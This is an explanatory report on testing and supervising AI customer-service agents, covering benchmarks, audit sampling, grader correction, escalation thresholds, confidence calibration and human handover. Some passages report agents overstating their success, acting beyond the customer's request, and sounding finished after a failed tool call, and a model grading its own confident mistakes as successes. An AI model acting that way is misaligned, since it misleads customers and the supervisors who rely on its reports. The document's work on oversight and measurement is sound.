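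Each simulated customer gets a goal and some facts. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed, which a program checks by searching for set strings of text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench because it brings out realistic failures, such as wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests.

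Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models, working in text, routinely pass more than 80% of the original airline, retail and telecom tasks. The company therefore added a banking test, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes as modeled on customer support at financial technology companies. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, and an average task needs information from 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. The best model passed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026. Giving the models the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so finding them was not the only difficulty. Some agents did everything the task required but failed because they also did something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card.

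Scores on the banking tasks have doubled since then. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs the benchmark.

Voice agents started further behind than text agents. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) turned 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks into phone calls with street noise, accents and interruptions. Voice agents passed 26% to 38% of them, while the best text model passed 85% of the same tasks in writing. Sierra's *τ-voice* puts the best voice score at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. By mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1 at 79.9%, GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra at 74.5% (from a single trial) and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. Sellers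 also use these tests in advertising. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) cites spoken versions of the τ tasks, including 97 banking tasks.

An average can hide large differences between callers. Ray and colleagues found that accents lowered performance more than noise or interruptions did, but only for some systems. With accented speech, xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean-audio performance, while Google's lost almost none. Both companies have since released newer models, and the accents came from synthetic voices, so a retailer that takes calls should test its own agent with a range of real speakers.

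### Succeeding every time

τ-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts. Palumbo and colleagues used the same measure, with four attempts, to judge their monitor. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. When GPT-5.5 had the top score on Sierra's banking tasks, it passed 37.4% of them on one attempt and 20.6% on all four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed about 2% (0.374⁴) on all four. The model must therefore complete some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time.

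If a retailer's agent fails a random tenth of refund requests, a customer who tries again will probably succeed. If it fails whenever someone paid with a gift card, trying again won't help, but supervisors can spot the pattern and send all gift-card refunds to a person. They can tell which problem they have by running each test case several times and checking whether the same cases fail each time.

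### What simulated customers leave out

Real customers are harder to serve than simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave their information up front and adapted to the agent's mistakes without complaint, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The models also rated the agent more highly than people did, with GPT-5.1 overstating its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale.

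Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test says that 24 of the test's 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

These scores can help a company choose a model, but the retailer has its own policy, tools and customers, so it needs its own test cases. The supervisors might write 40 cases for each of the five actions and run each case eight times, for a total of 1,600 simulated contacts. In at least a quarter of the cases, the right response should be to ask, refuse or escalate. Otherwise, an agent that always tries to help would score well. Employees should also play some of the customers and be as vague and impatient as real ones.

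### Replays and trial runs

Past contacts are closer to real demand. For refunds, the supervisors can take 500 closed requests, give the agent the order records, photos and messages that the representatives had, and compare its decisions with theirs. When the two differ, a supervisor decides which was right, since representatives make mistakes too. The supervisor should also check some of the cases where they agree.

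Whole conversations are harder to replay. If the agent asks a question that the representative never asked, the old transcript has no answer. To get around this at the British bank NatWest, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (*Helping Customers in Distress*, 2026) built "digital twins", simulated customers that a language model plays using a real phone transcript and the details of the disputed transaction. The bank's agent talks with customers who report a suspicious payment and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team takes it.

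In about 3,000 replayed cases, the agent classified more accurately than the bank's older phone-menu system, by 20.0% to 30.6% depending on the language model. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the experts tested in several rounds while the team was still improving the agent. Still, the smaller gain is consistent with simulated customers being easier to handle than people.

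The bank's agent also has to recognize when to stop and hand over, for example when a customer shows signs of vulnerability. Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% in all the main handoff scenarios. They measured this with trigger phrases that the testers had prepared, so the result doesn't cover distressed customers who use wording the testers didn't anticipate.

The last step before launch is a trial run at T0, in which the agent writes drafts and a representative sends, corrects or discards each one. The share of drafts that representatives correct or discard for a substantive reason is an estimate of the agent's error rate on live contacts. The trial also tests judgement, since the agent may propose to escalate a case that the representative can easily solve. At 2,000 refund requests a month, the retailer would collect 400 drafts in about six days.

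The trial probably understates errors, because a busy representative will let some bad drafts through. The software can check how many by hiding the draft in one contact out of ten until she has made her own decision.

### The audit sample

After launch, nobody reads most of the agent's replies before they go out, so supervisors need an audit sample. This is a set of contacts that software draws at random for a person to check, including contacts the agent never escalated.

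Suppose the supervisors audit 400 small refunds and find 12 errors, or 3%. Another 400 would have produced a somewhat different count, so they need a range. One standard method is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of contacts in it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 errors in 400 contacts, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. This is wide enough to affect the refund limit, which came from dividing the $2 cost of a check by the error share. The break-even amount could be anywhere from $38 to $118. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many audits.

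A sample without errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in 300 contacts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Supervisors who find no errors in 300 contacts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of contacts checked. With the retailer's 400 account closures a month, an error rate just under 1% would still mean about four wrongly closed accounts a month.

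The supervisors have 67 hours a month left after approvals. At 11.5 minutes per full review, that allows about 350 audits. A simple random sample of the 19,200 contacts that need no approval would include only 29 small refunds, so they should sample the costly actions more heavily. Over three months, they might audit 1,000 contacts as follows.

| Kind of request | Contacts a month | Audited in three months | Errors found | Error share and 95% interval | Estimated errors a month |
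|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) | 90 |
| Order lookups | 7,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) | 70 |
| Refunds up to $65 | 1,600 | 400 | 12 | 3% (1.7% to 5.2%) | 48 |
| Address changes | 1,600 | 200 | 2 | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) | 16 |

The supervisors found 18 errors in 1,000 audits, but the agent's overall error rate is not 1.8%, because refunds make up 40% of the sample and only 8% of contacts. The supervisors have to multiply the error rate for each kind of contact by the number of contacts of that kind, then add the results. This gives an estimated 224 errors in 19,200 contacts, or 1.2%. They can also audit a larger share of the refunds just below the $65 limit and weight the results in the same way. If the agent's software changes during the three months, they have to count the contacts before and after the change separately.

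The same audits can measure escalation recall if the auditor also records whether each contact needed a person. With the earlier figures, a random sample of 1,000 contacts that the agent kept would include about 11 missed escalations. The interval for that count gives a recall of between 84% and 94%.

### Correcting an automated grader

A language model can grade all 20,000 contacts, but it makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong contacts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct contacts that it passes. If θ is the true share of wrong contacts, then

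flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for θ, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

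Suppose the grader flags 8% of contacts as wrong, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true share of wrong contacts is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. Of 1,000 contacts, 40 are then wrong. The grader flags 32 of these and 48 of the 960 correct ones, for a total of 80, or 8%.

When errors are rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. The same 8% flag rate implies no errors at all if specificity is 92%, and a true error share of 6.5% if it is 97%. People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by checking contacts that the grader has already graded. If supervisors check 200 wrong contacts and 200 correct ones, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval for the true share that runs from zero to more than 7%, even though the grader has read all 20,000 contacts. If they instead audited 400 random contacts by hand and found 16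 errors, the interval would run from 2.5% to 6.4%.

The retailer's supervisors can measure a low error rate better with a plain audit, but the grader is more useful for finding errors to fix. In the example, 40% of the contacts it flags are wrong, compared with 4% of all contacts, so supervisors find ten times as many mistakes in an hour of reviewing flagged contacts as in an hour of reviewing contacts chosen at random.

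Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction for grader error becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction also misleads when a company measures the grader's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the rates made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A retailer that switches its agent to a new model should therefore check the grader again before comparing the two models.

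Graders can also be inconsistent. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reports that reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they graded the same material again. Splitting a policy into narrow questions, such as whether the customer asked for a person, and combining the answers with ordinary code made the verdicts much more stable.

How often an AI grader agrees with people depends on the question. When experts and GPT-4.1 gave yes-or-no ratings of conversations with NatWest's agent, they agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, such as whether the agent had its facts right and followed the rules. They agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration, where random answers would agree half the time. A company can let software check facts, but should have people judge whether the agent treated a distressed customer well.

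### Containment, resolution and satisfaction

The easiest figures to collect don't require anyone to check the agent's work. One is the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In the escalation example it is 88%, and the 200 customers who needed a person and didn't get one count as successes. If the agent's recall fell from 90% to 50%, with the same 600 unnecessary escalations, containment would rise to 92%.

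Vendors prefer to report resolution, but they define it themselves. Intercom's Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that it helped or stops replying without asking for a person. In May, a customer complained in a post on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), that silence does not reliably show that Fin solved the problem, and asked for a figure on customers who come back. Intercom has marked the request as released. In August, another post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), noted that Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, and asked about customers who return through another channel.

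The resolution rate also depends on the mix of requests. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that resolving 85% of password resets is a different achievement from resolving 65% of everything customers ask. The retailer's agent could report a resolution rate of 72% by resolving 90% of questions and order lookups and nothing else.

Satisfaction scores measure how the conversation felt. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants talked with two unnamed voice agents and chose the one they preferred. The most popular agent, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks, compared with 94.7% for the most successful agent. People liked quick replies and natural voices, and some conversations sounded as though the agent had done the job when its final tool call had failed. Ratings can also understate performance.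 On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that ratings fell for chats the agent handled alone, while repeat contacts barely changed.

The repeat-contact rate is the share of customers who make contact again about the same problem within a set period. It includes customers whose refund never arrived or whose polite conversation with the agent solved nothing. Suppose that 1,760 of the retailer's 17,600 contained contacts lead to another within seven days. The agent then solved at most 15,840 problems, or 79% of all contacts instead of 88%. To measure this, the retailer has to match customers across chat, phone and email. It needs a longer period for refunds, because customers may not notice that one is missing until their card statement comes. It should also compare the agent with human representatives on the same kind of request, since some repeat contacts have causes outside the agent's control,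 such as a parcel lost in the warehouse.

Some errors never lead to a repeat contact. A customer who received $60 by mistake won't write again to report it, and neither will one who gave up and started shopping elsewhere.

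## Deciding when the agent should escalate

The retailer's audits show that about 3% of small refunds go wrong, but some are much riskier than others. The agent is almost certainly right to pay when a photo clearly shows a shattered lamp, but it may well be wrong when the photo is blurred. An escalation rule has to distinguish between these cases while the customer waits.

### Deriving the threshold

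DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive such a rule by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of escalating. Escalating costs c_l, mostly the time of the person who takes over. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong. If the agent's probability of being right is p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

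The right-hand side is the escalation threshold.

Suppose an escalated case costs the retailer $6, since a chat of average length takes $3.85 of a representative's time and reading up on the case takes about $2 more. A wrong small refund costs about $40, the average payout of $35 plus the work of correcting the records. The threshold for small refunds is then 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. A wrong account closure costs about $300 in lost orders, so its threshold is 1 − 6/300 = 0.98.

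These thresholds fit the tiers the supervisors chose. The agent gets 97% of refunds right, so it should pay most small ones itself and escalate only the doubtful ones. It gets 90% of closures right, well below the 98% threshold, so a person should check them. The $65 refund limit came from the same comparison, solved for the amount instead of the probability.

The formula assumes that the person who takes over never makes a mistake. If people get a share e of cases wrong, escalating costs c_l + e × c_w, and the threshold falls by e, to 1 − e − c_l / c_w. If representatives get 3% of cases wrong, the retailer's thresholds drop to 0.82 for small refunds and 0.95 for closures. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches the same result for a small model that can pass a task to a stronger, more expensive one.

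Representatives probably make more mistakes on the cases that the agent finds hard, which Shaikh's basic model leaves out. If they misjudge one blurred photo in ten, the refund threshold for blurred photos is 0.75, and an agent that is 80% sure should issue the refund. Escalation makes more sense if the representative can do something the agent can't, such as asking the warehouse how it packed the lamp.

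The cost of escalating also changes during the day. If a long queue raises it from $6 to $12, the refund threshold falls to 0.70. A retailer that adjusts the threshold this way accepts more wrong refunds when it is busy, so it should adjust thresholds only for actions whose errors it can tolerate.

The agent can often lower the expected cost by asking the customer for more information. Suppose it is 80% sure that a refund is right and asks for another photo. Three times in four, the new photo makes it 95% sure and it pays. Otherwise its confidence drops to 35% and it escalates. Its average confidence is still 80%, but the expected cost falls from $6 to $3. Half of the remaining $3 comes from the risk of paying wrong refunds, and half from escalations. Shaikh proves that, in general, more evidence does not raise the expected chance of success but can still lead to better decisions. Asking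 is worthwhile here if the delay and annoyance cost less than $3.

### What overconfidence costs

The threshold works only if the agent's stated probability is accurate. Suppose the agent overstates its chance of being right by 0.10. It then escalates refunds only when the true probability is below 0.75. If the true probability is 0.80, the agent estimates 0.90 and pays the refund. The expected loss is 0.20 × $40 = $8, while escalating would have cost $6.

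An agent that understates its chances of being right by 0.10 also wastes money. It escalates a refund that it actually has a 0.90 probability of getting right, spending $6 to avoid an expected loss of $4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

| | Small refund | Account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action | $40 | $300 |
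| Threshold if people never err | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Threshold if people err in 3% of cases | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Threshold in effect if people never err but the agent overstates its chances by 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Overconfidence is most costly for account closures. The average closure has a true probability of 0.90 of being correct, but an agent with this bias would state 1.00 and close the account. The expected cost is $30, five times the cost of escalating.

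### How models decide in practice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on real decisions people had made. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of decisions, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as an extra check.

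Each case came with a hint and its accuracy. One hint, for example, was that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy of the hints to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

Implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 90% for four of the models. Based on the researchers' fitted line, two of those four would escalate more than half the time even with perfect hints. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

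The researchers then removed the hints to measure the models' own estimates of their accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

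In another test, the researchers told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation. Under that rule, acting is the better choice only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The researchers also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
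|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even with both changes, the models chose wrongly in 13% to 21% of cases. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost. Afterwards it made almost no mistakes, even on film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the hints, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time without the hints.

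A company can therefore use ordinary code to compare the probability with the threshold, and concentrate on estimating that probability accurately. Its audits can provide much of the information that the hints provided in the experiment.

All of these tasks were choices between two options with fixed, known costs, and none involved customer service. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition. Later studies do not repeat the experiment, but several measure how well newer models estimate their own chances of success.

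In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

Some later models are better calibrated. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of Google's Gemini Flash on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was about 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, found that newer models are not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.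 The retailer should therefore recheck its agent's calibration whenever it changes models.

### Correcting the agent's stated confidence

The test closest to customer service uses requests that employees send to their company's IT department. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assumes a cost of 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. The formula gives a threshold of 0.80.

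Gupta first trained a simple statistical classifier on 33,486 past tickets and tried several cut-offs on separate data. A cut-off of 0.60, not 0.80, gave the lowest total cost, which implies that this classifier's scores understated its accuracy. With that cut-off, the share of tickets sent to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and total cost fell by 38%.

Language models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its instructions, gave every ticket a confidence of 100% and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta corrected the scores using tickets with known answers, but this only lowered every score to 48%. That was about right on average, but with the same score on every ticket, there was no way to pick out the ones the model had got right. After correction, seven of the eight language-model set-ups sent every ticket to a person. The models were small or old, and Gupta gave them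 only the names of the eight categories, without definitions, so a better set-up might do well.

A confidence signal has to match the agent's average accuracy and also be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong.

The retailer can check both with its trial run. Suppose representatives review 400 of the agent's drafts for small refunds, and the software records the agent's confidence in each.

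| Stated confidence | Refunds | Wrong | Share right | Average loss if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 300 | 2 | 99% | $0.27 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 60 | 3 | 95% | $2.00 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 25 | 4 | 84% | $6.40 |
| Below 0.90 | 15 | 3 | 80% | $8.00 |

Escalation costs $6, so the agent should escalate the refunds in the bottom two rows. The cut-off for its stated confidence is 0.95, although the threshold for the true probability is 0.85. If the agent applied 0.85 to its stated confidence, it would handle all 25 refunds in the third row itself.

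The savings are small, however. If the agent paid all 400 refunds, the 12 errors would cost $480. With the cut-off, the retailer would spend $240 on 40 escalations and lose $200 on the five remaining errors, for a total of $440. That saves $40 on 400 refunds, or $160 a month on 1,600 small refunds. The error share in the third row is also uncertain. With 4 errors in 25 refunds, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and escalation saves money only if it is above 15%.

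For account closures, the retailer would need much more evidence before letting the agent act on high confidence. A threshold of 0.98 allows an error rate of 2%. To be 95% sure that closures above some confidence level have an error rate of at most 2%, the supervisors would have to check about 150 of them and find no errors.

### Where a confidence signal can come from

The model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared it with other signals on 278 simulated airline, retail and telecom contacts and 200 other tasks that required tools. They scored each signal by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

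Among the five models tested, the best scores for judging how well they had handled their own contacts were 0.71 in retail, 0.70 for the airline and 0.85 in telecom. Scores varied widely, and one model scored only 0.23 on the airline tasks, which means it was usually more confident about its failures than its successes. The probabilities that models assign to their own words, which some suppliers make available, were even less reliable than these self-assessments.

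Training can make an agent's stated confidence a better predictor of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when the confidence it stated during a task matched how the task ended. On recorded tasks in a simulated online shop, its AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. But in two other settings, a formula using only the number of steps so far and output length did at least as well as the trained model. The method also requires control over the model's training, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

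A second kind of signal is whether the agent does the same thing each time the software runs it on a task. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times. Comparing which tools the agent used gave an average AUROC of about 0.71, taking the best variant for each model and set of tasks, against 0.69 for self-assessment. Comparing only the closing messages gave 0.60. No signal was reliable for every model and every kind of task.

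A company can't easily copy this method during a live contact, because a real customer won't have the same conversation four times. The software could repeat only the agent's next step, but when Bouchard and Chauhan tried that on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Agreement also can't reveal an error the agent makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with two kinds of self-assessment on hard exam questions, 50 per test, and found none of the three reliable enough to use alone.

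The third option is a separate checker, a model that reviews the proposed action before it goes through. Its instructions affect how well its confidence matches the results. When Kaddour and colleagues told the checker to look for faults instead of asking it whether the work was correct, the average gap between its confidence and the results fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost of each check rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

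For GPT-5.2-Codex, the fault-finding checker lowered its confidence in good and bad work by about the same amount, so it was no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, it also seemed to help tell good work from bad, but the sample was too small to be sure. In each case the same model did the work and checked it. The retailer could tell its checker to look for a reason not to pay a refund, such as an earlier claim for the same lamp.

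The last source is the agent's past accuracy on similar cases. Zhang and colleagues store each finished task with the model's stated confidence and the graded result. For a new task, their software finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model was about as confident, and calculates the share that succeeded. The model then reads these records and states its confidence again, and the software averages that confidence with the success rate.

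On AppWorld, where failed work often looks fine, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. Across all tests, the success rate was 4.8 points higher on average when the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence were excluded. On reasoning, coding and image questions, the method matched or beat measuring agreement across ten answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost.

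The grades must come from something other than the model. Zhang and colleagues got good results with a separate AI grader that agreed with the correct grades 91% of the time. When the model graded its own work, the records were worse than having no grades, because it marked its confident mistakes as successes. Records from another model were also less useful, which matters when a software update changes the model.

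For the retailer, past accuracy is the best place to start, because the supervisors' audits already produce independent grades. But its 400 audited refunds contain only 12 errors, far fewer than the tests by Zhang and colleagues had to learn from, so the 50 cases most similar to a given refund would include one or two. That may be enough to show that gift-card refunds go wrong more often than others, but not to show which of two broken-lamp refunds is more likely to be wrong. The checker can look at the details of a single refund, and the software can use agreement for narrow questions without side effects, such as whether a photo shows damage.

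### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Some contacts should go to a person no matter how sure the agent is. For example, a customer who asks for a person should get one even if the agent is 99% sure, and correct, that it can solve the problem. In some places, the customer has a legal right to one. The retailer uses six triggers that escalate a contact regardless of the agent's confidence.

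| Trigger | Example | What detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | The customer presses the button or types "let me talk to someone" | Software for the button, a language model for free text | Immediate transfer |
| Danger or vulnerability | The lamp gave someone an electric shock, or the customer seems confused and distressed | A separate language model, plus a list of words | Immediate transfer to a trained representative |
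| Missing policy | A lamp broke during a move that the retailer arranged | The agent finds no page that covers the case | Transfer |
| Limit reached | The refund is above $65 | Software | A supervisor approves or refuses |
| Repeated failure | The refund tool fails twice, or the customer makes the same request three times | A counter | Transfer |
| Rising frustration | "This is ridiculous" | A language model | The agent offers a person |

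Fixed rules should decide as many escalations as possible. If the agent decides for itself when to escalate, that decision depends on the same judgement that may have failed. Software also applies a rule, such as a refund limit, the same way every time, so supervisors can test it once and know when it will trigger an escalation.

The timing of escalation checks also matters. Klaviyo, a marketing software company that also sells a customer-service agent, explains in *How to configure escalation rules* that its software checks the rules before the agent writes a reply. A message that matches a rule goes straight to a person. The rules can add escalations but can't prevent them.

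Fin lets companies set both fixed rules and guidance in ordinary language. The rules use data, such as an order total or a customer's status. The guidance covers behavior that data doesn't capture, but Fin applies only one piece of guidance per conversation, the first that matches in the company's order of priority. Suppose the first item tells Fin to offer a person when a customer repeats a question, and a later one tells it to transfer anyone who reports an injury. If an injured customer repeats her question, Fin might only offer her a person instead of transferring her. Safety instructions therefore belong at the top of the list or in fixed rules.

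Fixed rules are a poor way to interpret what customers write. A rule triggered by the word "fire" would transfer a customer who is buying a fire pit and miss one who writes that smoke came out of the plug. Atreya and colleagues describe how NatWest's agent uses a second language model to detect signs of vulnerability or a wish to end the chat, then directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

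A language model can also detect the trigger while ordinary code decides what follows. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a live customer-service agent built this way. The model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or propose a transfer, and code counts the questions and the requests for a person. The code stops the agent from asking more questions once it has asked enough. The counts reset when the customer changes the subject.

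In a review of live contacts, the new agent was accurate in 89.5% of cases, compared with 79.0% for the older system. But the researchers had not yet fully measured whether it asked questions or transferred customers at the right times, so the result is little evidence of how well it escalates. Their code can also reject a transfer that the model proposes, and a customer who asks once for a person may not get one. The retailer should let its code add transfers but never block one that a customer has asked for.

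Frustration is the least certain trigger for escalation. As the NatWest ratings showed, people and AI models often disagree about whether a customer is frustrated, so a forced transfer could be based on a misreading. Offering a transfer instead lets the customer decide. By default, Fin offers a person once per conversation when a customer is upset or repeats herself over three turns, and transfers her immediately if she clearly asks for one.

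Offering customers a person can also lead to unnecessary transfers. Fin's head of customer support, Declan Ivory, warns in *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* that most customers accept such an offer even when the agent could have solved the problem, so he advises companies to write escalation guidance for the narrowest possible situations. He gives no figures, and Fin has reason to prefer fewer transfers because it advertises its agent's resolution rate. Customers who accept may also simply prefer a person.

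### Finding over-escalation and under-escalation

The supervisors need to find both unnecessary and missed escalations, because a change that reduces one often increases the other.

Mazza and Levi split the check into two questions for an AI grader. The grader judges from the whole conversation whether the contact needed a person, and from the agent's last reply alone whether the agent escalated. Ordinary code then compares the answers. A contact that needed a person but wasn't escalated is an under-escalation, and one that was escalated without needing a person is an over-escalation.

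Under a strict definition, an agent escalates only if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a specialist or tells her that a person will contact her. Giving her a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count, since she would have to start again herself. Without this distinction, an agent could seem to escalate well by telling customers to call someone else.

To reduce over-escalation, supervisors need to know what triggered each transfer. Fin records the reason, from 15 possibilities such as a customer's request or a failed tool, and the rule responsible. If representatives also mark whether each case needed a person, supervisors can compare the triggers. For example, if frustration triggered 400 of the retailer's 2,400 monthly escalations and only 140 of those needed a person, it would account for 260 of the 600 unnecessary escalations. A sensible first step would then be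 for the agent to offer frustrated customers a transfer instead of making one automatically. Even if some transfers that customers request prove unnecessary, that doesn't justify making people harder to reach.

Supervisors can test the confidence threshold in a similar way. When the agent escalates a refund because it is unsure, the software saves the decision the agent would have made and hides it from the representative until they have decided. If the agent would have been right in 95% of these cases, the threshold is too high. Supervisors can also audit a larger share of the cases just above the threshold, where the agent acts alone. If more than 15% of those small refunds are wrong, the threshold is too low.

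Random audits catch some missed escalations. To find more, supervisors can start by reviewing contacts where the customer asked for a person more than once, left mid-conversation or came back within a week. They can also write test conversations that word each escalation trigger in several ways, including indirect ones such as "my mother can't manage on her own and I don't know what to do".

When supervisors find a missed escalation, they should check whether the agent noticed the problem. Trinh and colleagues found that some agents act confidently on a wrong belief without noticing that information is missing. Others recognize their uncertainty but still make the mistake, and some ask many vague questions. If the agent noticed that the policy didn't cover a case and went ahead anyway, a fixed rule can stop it next time. If it never noticed, a rule that relies on the agent to report uncertainty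 won't help, and the retailer needs a separate checker or a person's approval for that kind of case.

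## Handing the customer to a person

A representative who takes over an escalated contact joins a conversation already under way, with a customer who may already be annoyed. The most detailed evidence on what happens next comes from Taobao, where Wang and colleagues tested an agent that workers could watch and replace.

### The Taobao experiment

Taobao's customer-service workers are freelancers who answer chats remotely. From 1 to 14 August 2024, all 647 workers in the study handled their chats without the agent as a baseline. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while the other 345 continued without it. The researchers compared how each group's results had changed, using 680,676 chats.

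The agent took only standard problems, and its supervisors had about three chats open at once. Alibaba labeled the standard chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the ones the agent started to the ones a person handled throughout.

| Chats | Length | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | Repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (5.8%) | 15% shorter | Down 0.412 | Up 2.3 points, which could be chance |
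| Other (94.2%) | 2% shorter | Up 0.091 | No clear change |
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

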